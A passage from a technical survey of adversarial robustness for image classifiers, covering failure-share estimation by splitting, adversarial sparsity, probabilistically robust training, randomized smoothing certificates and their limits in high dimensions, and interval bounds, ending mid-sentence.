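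The failure share is the product of the fractions of copies that survived each round. If six rounds each keep a tenth and 40% of the copies in the seventh are errors, the share is $0.1^6\times0.4=4\times10^{-7}$. Because each round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, the computation grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the share. Reaching the cap of $2\times10^{-194}$ would take 194 rounds, or about two billion runs of the classifier at 1,000 steps per copy.

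If the ball contains no error, the bar never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a chosen floor and report a share of zero. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$. With that floor, the method would report zero for the cap even though the classifier has an adversarial example at half the tested distance.

One test compared splitting with plain sampling on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 properties that the network violates. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations. Splitting found all 172 and typically took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Neither method reported a violation for the other 328 properties.

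On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, estimates from splitting agreed with those from five billion plain random draws wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Splitting needed more steps per copy to reach similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many pixel values as MNIST digits. The method also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

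Splitting relies on the scores to guide it towards errors, so, like any search, it can fail when they don't. The copies may never enter a small pocket of errors if the scores don't lead towards it. The $3/N$ bound also doesn't apply when splitting reports zero. The estimates are unbiased only if the copies spread perfectly over each region, and a limited number of random steps spreads them only approximately.

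Webb and colleagues used the method to track an MNIST network as it was trained to be provably robust up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The typical failure share at radius 0.2 fell as training continued, but at 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 epochs. The proportion of images with a failure share below the floor is an upper estimate of the proportion that are fully robust, and the proportion with certificates is a lower estimate. At the larger radii, computing the certificates took more memory than the GPU had, so only the upper estimate was available.

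### How far a restricted attack has to look

A failure share of $10^{-194}$ is hard to interpret, and comparing two such numbers gives little indication of how easily an attacker would succeed. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, proposed a measure that combines random sampling with an attack. They choose a random direction and measure the angle by which an attacker has to turn away from it to find an error. Adversarial sparsity is the average of this angle over random directions. A larger value means that errors are harder to find.

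For ℓ2 perturbations, they estimate the angle by binary search between 0 and 180 degrees. At each step, PGD looks for an error among perturbations of length ε within the current angle of the chosen direction. If it finds one, the search tries a smaller angle, and if not, a larger one. Ten steps in each of 100 directions take a few seconds per image on a small network.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, they start from a random corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved up or down by ε. They then put the pixel values in a random order and count how many, starting from the first, PGD must be allowed to change before it finds an error. The other values keep their random changes.

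For a flat boundary, the failing cap reaches an angle of $\arccos(D/\varepsilon)$ from the normal. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the normal, so its angle to the cap is close to $\arcsin(D/\varepsilon)$. In the earlier example, this angle is 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, although the cap fills only $2\times10^{-194}$ of the sphere. Sparsity therefore gives the same information as the margin when the boundary is flat. Olivier and Raj's measurements are consistent with this. The angle varied between directions with a standard deviation below 0.022 radians, and a flat boundary would give about 0.018.

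On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the undefended network had a sparsity of 0.180 and the PGD-trained network had a sparsity of 0.553. If the decision boundaries were flat, these values would correspond to margins of about 0.09 and 0.26. The averages include only images on which the attack succeeds, so the PGD-trained network's figure excludes its most robust images.

The measure also separates defences that robust accuracy ranks together:

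| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Norm | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, extra data | ℓ2 | 80.5% | 0.590 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | ℓ2 | 80.4% | 0.545 |
| Rade and Moosavi | ℓ∞ | 57.5% | 209 |
| Huang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 57.5% | 227 |
| Huang and colleagues, averaged weights | ℓ∞ | 57.5% | 230 |

Among the robust networks, those with higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attack often had lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images with the fewest errors around them. Those images then drop out of the average, leaving the harder ones. Sparsity can therefore fall even as a defence improves, so comparisons are fairest between networks with similar robust accuracy.

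Sparsity can also change when accuracy under attack stays at zero. Compressing the image with JPEG raised ℓ∞ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, and smoothing it raised sparsity to 77.7, but neither helped in ℓ2. RICAP, an augmentation that pastes pieces of several images together, raised it to 105. Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression and smoothing remove some harmful perturbations rather than merely hiding the gradient. The evidence is indirect because they measured sparsity with PGD. They adapted their attacks to the compression and smoothing, but if any gradient masking remained, PGD would miss nearby errors and the measured sparsity would be too high.

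Sparsity does not count perturbations, despite the paper's title. If errors are scattered evenly over the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, sparsity falls by about one each time their number doubles. But errors usually cluster, and sparsity can then be unrelated to their number. Olivier and Raj imagine a classifier that errs whenever one particular pixel value goes up. Half of all corners are errors, so half of the random starting corners need no changes. The others become errors only when that pixel value is changed, which happens on average halfway through the random order. For a small colour photograph, the sparsity is then about 768, far above the PGD-trained network's 277, even though the classifier errs at half of all corners.

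### Training for a small failure share

Noise training lowers the average loss over random perturbations. In 2022, Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust learning, which aims for a correct answer on all but a small share ρ of perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a middle course between ordinary training and adversarial training. The training loss is the conditional value at risk, a measure that averages the loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations:

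$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_\delta\big[\max(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

This method draws random perturbations and trains on the average of the highest losses, where ρ is the fraction of losses included. With 20 draws and ρ = 10%, for example, it averages the two highest losses. At ρ = 1 it averages all of them, which is the same as noise training. As ρ shrinks, the method approaches training on the worst case, provided that the trainer draws enough perturbations.

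Testing 20 random perturbations gives very little information about the worst direction. For a small colour photograph and a flat boundary that weights all pixel values equally, the most harmful of 20 perturbations drawn uniformly at random typically moves the image only about a fiftieth as far towards the boundary as an attacker with the same ℓ∞ limit can.

In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared this method, with 20 draws, against noise training and adversarial training. The benchmark contains 229 trained networks across seven datasets. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns on noise give the average share of random perturbations under which correctly classified images keep their label:

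| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Uniform noise, 0.03 | Uniform noise, 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 25 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

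AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors. The network trained on conditional value at risk had 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look partly robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* claims that this training needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but here it took twice as long as PGD training.

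Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives robustness to random noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. Their measure favours this conclusion because it leaves out images that the network misclassifies before noise is added. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the noise. At 0.03, this share is 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the PGD-trained one, but at 0.12 it is 66% and 80%. However, another network that they trained on Gaussian noise also reaches 80% at 0.12, with 93.3% clean accuracy. If random noise is the only concern, the accuracy lost through adversarial training is a real disadvantage, and simple noise training can do as well or better.

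The benchmark draws 100 perturbations per image, which is enough to estimate averages over a test set but not to judge single images. A classifier that makes no errors on an image in 100 draws could still fail on 3% of all the perturbations that could be drawn. The benchmark also counts the images on which the classifier fails for at most 1% of perturbations, which here means at most one error in 100 draws. An image with a true failure rate of 3% would be counted about one time in five.

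### Training against typical adversarial examples

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, search for adversarial examples but give less weight to the most extreme ones they find. For each training image, the search starts from random noise. Each step adds a little Gaussian noise, then follows the gradient towards a higher loss and a shorter distance from the original image. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, samples from a distribution that favours images both close to the original and likely to be misclassified, so it does not always return the worst one.

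The trainer then weights the examples in a batch in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$, so those with a higher loss count for less. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir suggest a β of about 0.001. At that value, an example with a loss of 5 receives only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of zero, so the weighting can have little effect on training.

They also prove a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer under noise. The bound contains several terms from information theory, but the proof shows that they add up to the average loss in noise, multiplied by a constant. The theorem therefore reduces to

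$$\text{failure share}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_\delta\,[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)]}{\text{lowest loss at any error}} .$$

When a classifier mislabels an image, it assigns the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the denominator is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the average loss in noise is 0.05, the failure share is at most about 7%. Ordinary noise training already minimizes the numerator, which is this average loss, so the theorem supports noise training at least as directly as it supports the new method.

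The experiments compare the method with several forms of adversarial training but not with noise training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy in noise was 95.5% at a scale of 0.1 and 80.6% at 0.2, compared with 95.3% and 77.0% after PGD training. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 32.5%, down from 45.8% after PGD training, which the paper calls "a nominal decrease". On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the method gained eight points in noise at 0.2 and lost nearly seven under PGD attack.

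The paper attributes much of the gain to the weights. Removing them on CIFAR-100 lowered the result at 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% for the larger network but made no difference for the ResNet-18. Adding them to PGD training helped in some settings and slightly hurt in others. The weights are so nearly equal that variation between training runs could plausibly explain these differences.

### Do rare errors matter?

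Supporters of probabilistic robustness argue from what engineers can realistically achieve. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that never fails, or to prove it if they did, but a manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough. For that decision, a measured failure rate is more useful than knowing only that some error exists. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds the theoretical argument that, in high dimensions, a classifier can be robust to most perturbations and still match the best possible accuracy on clean data, whereas adversarial robustness can require giving up some of that accuracy.

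The same geometry makes the weaker goal easy to meet. With perturbations of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier needs a margin of only 0.042 to keep its failure share below 1%. Because this margin is so small, requiring it barely restricts the classifier and gives it little protection.

Critics object that an attacker does not sample at random. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be zero, but they argue that it could be useful where perturbations are harder to craft than in research datasets. However, an attacker who can search needs only one of the remaining 1%, and Square Attack can search without access to the gradient. Webb and colleagues accept that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest error may matter more than how common errors are.

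Even without an attacker, whether a rare error is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A camera that classifies 30 images a second handles about 2.6 million a day, so a failure rate of one in a million means two or three errors a day. A failure rate estimated from random samples also holds only for the kind of noise sampled. The noise-trained networks that Ford and colleagues tested did well in shot noise but misclassified most images when the contrast was severely reduced.

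## Certificates obtained by adding noise

A network that labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image correctly may still err at a point very close to the image. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by using a different classifier to give the answer. Given a base network $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often to copies of the image with Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+z)=c\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

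The vote share of each label is an average over a wide cloud of points around $x$. A small change to the image moves the cloud only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and no label's share can change much, however erratic $f$ is. A thin region of errors close to the image contains very little of the cloud, so it barely affects the vote. A network trained on noisy images but used without the vote lacks this protection, because its output still depends on a single point.

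Other researchers had used votes of this kind as a defence without proving that they worked. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one, but both underestimated the radius within which the classifier is protected. Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius in 2019.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose $f$ gives label A to a share of at least $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and any other label to a share of at most $p_B$. Then $g(x+\delta)=A$ for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 length below

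$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The class probabilities sum to 1, so $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, and substituting that value gives the simpler radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the same half-space relation that only estimates the margin of an ordinary network, but for the smoothed classifier it is a proven lower bound. With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

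To prove the simpler version, fix a perturbation δ and ask how low A's share can fall when the centre of the cloud moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Since the share at $x$ is all that anyone knows about $f$, the proof has to allow for the worst network with that share. Such a network errs on $1-p_A$ of the original cloud, and it does most damage if its errors lie where the move adds the most weight. At the point $x+z$, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

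$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^\top z}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ reaches in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore errs on everything beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, makes precise. The plane lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, because it has to cut off exactly $1-p_A$ of the original cloud. After the move, A's share is still at least

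$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half until δ reaches the plane. In the example, A keeps at least 91% of the vote after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1.0. Only the length of δ enters the formula, so the guarantee is the same in every direction.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some network has the same vote shares at $x$ but makes $g$ change its answer. If $f$ is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and $R$ is its true margin at $x$.

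### Choose, sample, bound, return

Computing $p_A$ exactly would mean running the network on every possible noise vector, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure called CERTIFY. The procedure first runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label as the candidate. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many receive that label. It uses fresh copies because the candidate may have been the most common label partly by chance, in which case reusing the first sample would overestimate $p_A$.

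CERTIFY uses the count to compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, the smallest share compatible with the result at a chosen error probability α, usually 0.001. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise it abstains. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the bound is about 0.990, which gives a radius of 1.16 for σ = 0.5. If only 50,400 do, the bound is just below one half and CERTIFY abstains.

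Sampling also caps the certified radius. If all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $n$ = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. A million copies would raise the cap only to 4.35σ. Certifying larger radii therefore requires stronger noise, which hides more of the image.

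Predicting a label without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies per ImageNet picture, a prediction took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, and accuracy was 65%. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this rule with a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$, which may leave the correct label with barely more than half of the vote. The procedure will then often abstain even though the output of $g$ has not changed.

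### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which *Position* (2025) treats as a model in its own right. The base network may still misclassify a point very close to $x$, or even $x$ itself, so an engineer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base network alone to save time has no guarantee. The certificate shows only that the label is constant within the certified radius, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy excludes misclassified test images, however large their radius.

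Each certificate has a probability of up to α of being false, so at α = 0.001 a test set of 10,000 images could contain ten false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic certificates, argues that even this rate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The second claim is weak. With 100,000 unanimous copies, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and using three times as many copies restores it. However, no number of copies brings the error probability to zero.

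Computation time is a more practical obstacle. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Base networks that can cope with noise

The theorem holds for any base network, but a network trained only on clean images usually mislabels noisy ones, so no label wins the vote by enough to give a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Such training alone does little against attacks, but it is much better at making the network accurate on noisy images, which is all the vote requires to give a guarantee.

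Adding more noise makes it possible to certify robustness to larger perturbations, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (Cohen et al., 2019) reports this trade-off on ImageNet for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.25, accuracy was 67% on clean images, and certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, 12% of images could be certified at a radius of 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%.

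Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained the base network on adversarial examples for the vote. Their attack looks for the image $x'$ near $x$ that maximizes

$$-\ln\,\mathbb E_z\big[p_y(x'+z)\big],$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the base network gives to the correct label. They then add noise to $x'$ and train on the result. The position of the logarithm is important. Suppose the attack compares two candidates using two noisy copies of each. The correct label has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 for one candidate, and 0.4 and 0.4 for the other. The second candidate is worse for the vote, since its average probability is 0.40 against 0.45. Averaging the logarithms instead would favour the first candidate, because a single copy with a tiny probability dominates that average. Cohen and colleagues had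 tried attacks of that kind and found them ineffective.

The new training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, because it trains the network on adversarially perturbed images without added noise.

### Removing the noise first

A system can also clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which then needed no retraining. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base network $f$, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

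Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such a model learns to restore pictures scaled by $\sqrt{a_t}$ and mixed with noise of variance $1-a_t$, where $a_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. Carlini and colleagues picked the step where $(1-a_t)/a_t=\sigma^2$, so that the model's noise level matches that of the smoothing noise, and scaled each noisy copy by $\sqrt{a_t}$. The diffusion model estimates the clean picture in one pass, and an ordinary classifier labels that estimate. One pass gave better accuracy than the hundreds of small steps that diffusion models use to generate pictures, probably because each step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

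Without retraining, this system reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. At radius 3.0 it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. It relied on large models trained on extra data, so the gain does not come from denoising alone.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, attribute part of the weakness to the denoiser. If the denoiser estimates the noise added to a picture $x$ as $\hat z$ when the true noise is $z$, the cleaned picture is $x+(z-\hat z)$. The leftover error grows with σ, and it leaves the classifier to label pictures unlike those it trained on. They therefore adjust random noise with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss on the cleaned picture, then fine-tune the classifier on the resulting cleaned pictures.

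These are the certified accuracies of the methods, with σ chosen separately for each radius:

| Base network | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 29% | 19% | 12% | 43% | 22% |
| Trained on attacks against the vote (2019) | 56% | 37% | 28% | 20% | 58% | 38% |
| Special denoiser (2020) | 33% | 6% | – | – | 41% | 19% |
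| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on the worst noise (2025) | 74% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a standard error of more than four points. Their lead over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues obtained on 1,000 images is therefore within sampling error, although they call their results a new state of the art. The gains at larger radii are more convincing. In the same tests, fine-tuning on the worst noise gave 56% at radius 1.5 and 29% at radius 3.0, compared with 49% and 22% for random noise.

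Some papers, including that of Hedayatnia and colleagues, also report the average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that this average can be arbitrarily large for a useless classifier. For instance, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on a tenth of them, and its vote is always unanimous. With 100,000 copies, its average certified radius is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. The paper also found that methods with a larger average often do worse on difficult images.

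### A noise level for each image

Choosing a different σ for each radius overstates a method's performance, because a deployed system has to use one σ for all of them. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested diffusion denoising on ImageNet in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. With σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, because using 10,000 noisy copies of each image caps the radius at 3.2σ, or 1.6. With σ = 1.0, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0.

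Fixing this by choosing the best σ for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the proof compares two clouds of noise with the same width. If the system uses σ = 0.25 at $x$ and σ = 1.0 at a nearby point, the vote at that point may go to another label even if the point is within the radius computed at $x$. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case where this happens to an earlier method.

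Sun and colleagues showed that the noise level σ may vary as long as it is constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ by vote, and certify a radius within which that choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the error probabilities of the two votes add up. On ImageNet, with a fine-tuned classifier, the system certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. The leading earlier method with adjustable noise certified fewer images at the first two radii but more at 2.0 (25.2%). A fixed σ of 0.5 was still slightly better up to radius 1.5, so the benefit is that one system works over a wider range of radii. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

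### Cheaper certificates and weaker guarantees

Some improvements need no extra computation. The simple formula replaces $p_B$ with $1-p_A$, which loses information when the votes against the leading label are spread over many others. With $p_A$ = 0.6 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the simple formula gives a radius of 0.25σ and the full one gives 0.77σ. With $p_A$ = 0.45 and the same $p_B$, the simple formula gives no certificate, but the full one still gives 0.58σ. The full formula requires bounding several vote shares at once, which normally makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces that loss on ImageNet by correcting for only three to five effective classes instead of all 1,000.

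Larger reductions in computation usually change what the certificate guarantees. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote shares and then calibrates its predictions on held-out images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take little computation and have marginal guarantees, which limit the error rate averaged over images from some distribution. A marginal guarantee is suitable for reporting results on a test set. Unlike CERTIFY's guarantee, however, it does not bound the error for a particular image, and it may fail if an attacker chooses which images to submit.

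In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate all but the network's last layer with a linear function around the image. They use this to calculate how noise would spread the output scores, then sample from a distribution fitted to that spread instead of running the network on noisy copies. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and claim to preserve the formal guarantee. That claim is doubtful because their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation is meant for short noise vectors, whereas noise with σ = 0.25 typically has length 14 on CIFAR-10.

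### Does the guarantee shrink in high dimensions?

The formula for $R$ does not contain the number of dimensions, so a fixed radius may represent a smaller visible change in a larger image. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224-pixel-wide image produces a 56-pixel-wide one and divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ can be four times as large for the larger image, which gives four times the radius. The same visible change also has four times the ℓ2 length in the larger image, so the larger radius only covers the same visible changes as the smaller radius does in the smaller image.

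*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius to $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball containing slightly more than a share $p_A$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as the dimension grows.

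The number of dimensions affects smoothing when a class occupies a narrow region. Suppose a base network labels everything within a distance of 10 from a picture "panda" and everything else "gibbon". The picture has a margin of 10, but in 3,072 dimensions its noisy copies lie about 55σ away. With σ above 0.18, most of them fall outside the region, and the majority vote is "gibbon". Smoothing can thus create errors that the base network did not make. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses regions of this kind and shows that the largest certifiable radius falls as the dimension rises.

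### The barrier for ℓ∞

An ℓ2 ball of radius $R$ contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius $R/\sqrt d$. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore also protects against changes of up to 4.6 brightness levels in every pixel value. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only 0.66 of a level, which is less than the smallest change a digital image can record. Covering a change of 4/255 in every value would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius would require noise with σ = 1.6 even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, and pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

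Other noise distributions have the same problem. Suppose each pixel value receives independent noise from any common distribution with standard deviation $s$, and an attacker adds ε to every value. The attack raises the sum of the values by $d\varepsilon$, while the noise changes it by about $s\sqrt d$. The attack therefore shifts the sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt d/s$ standard deviations, or about 12 for an ImageNet picture with ε = 8/255 and $s$ = 1. A base classifier that only compares this sum with a threshold could give one label to almost every noisy copy of $x$ and another to almost every noisy copy of $x+\delta$. Since a certificate has to allow for such a classifier, $s$ must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

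Three papers from 2020 turned this difficulty into theorems. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that noise which guarantees an ℓ$_p$ radius of ε for every base classifier, with $p>2$, must have an average square of at least order

$$d^{\,1-2/p}\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

in 99% of the pixel values, where Δ is the gap between the two highest vote shares. For ℓ∞ the power of $d$ is 1, so the noise eventually swamps the picture. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each value and found that the largest certifiable radius falls at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate.

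Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the most general of these limits. A certificate that uses only the probabilities of labels under random noise cannot give useful accuracy beyond a radius of order $d^{1/p-1/2}$ for $p>2$, or $1/\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞, even if the noise differs from image to image. They regard Blum and colleagues' result as indirect evidence, since large noise does not by itself prove that the classifier is useless.

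### Noise shaped for another norm

For ℓ1 perturbations, the choice of noise can bring a real gain. Suppose every pixel value receives uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and λ, so the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the image by $v$ moves the cube, and at most a fraction $\|v\|_1/(2\lambda)$ of the old cube lies outside the new one. The vote share of the leading label can fall by no more than that fraction, so a label with share $p_A$ keeps its majority for every ℓ1 perturbation smaller than

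$$R_1=2\lambda\Big(p_A-\frac12\Big).$$

Yang and colleagues give a general formula that covers this case and two others. At the same standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value, the certified ℓ1 radii are:

| Vote share | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, and Laplace noise when it is nearly unanimous. In practice, uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise at every radius Yang and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise, and at 4.0 it was 25% and 14%. Training that also encourages similar outputs on clean and noisy images raised certified accuracy with uniform noise to 55% at 1.0 and 39% at 4.0.

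### Learning more than the vote shares

The impossibility results leave open whether more information about the base network could improve a certificate. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes collecting this information with noise that differs from the smoothing noise. In the example with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99, the worst network errs beyond a plane at distance 1.16. Under weaker noise with σ = 0.4, that network would be correct on 99.8% of noisy copies. If the real network is correct on 99.99%, it cannot be the worst one, and the true radius may be larger than 1.16.

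*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling randomized smoothing, a method of this kind, as a possible solution. It also points to work that reduces the number of dimensions, on the assumption that natural images vary along far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Both approaches depend on properties of a particular network or dataset, unlike the original theorem. The review found little work that tried to solve the dimension problem rather than analyse it.

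## Certificates obtained by bounding the network

Randomized smoothing uses only a base network's predictions and certifies their majority vote. Bounding methods instead use the network's weights to calculate limits on its scores anywhere in the ball. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. The calculation uses no random samples, so the conclusion is certain rather than very probable.

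### Intervals on a small network

Take a network with two inputs and one output,

$$y=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. At the point (1, 0.5) the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to 0.1, so $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum then lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the largest difference from the smallest sum, and the smallest difference from the largest sum, gives an output between 0.6 and 1.4.

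The true range is narrower. When both relu inputs are positive, $y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2. To reach 0.6, $x_1$ would have to be 0.9 in the sum and 1.1 in the difference at the same time. Interval arithmetic allows this because it tracks only the range of each number, not how the numbers depend on each other. If the network outputs "cat" whenever $y$ is above 0.7, it is robust at this radius, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

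The same calculation works for a layer of any size. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, write it as

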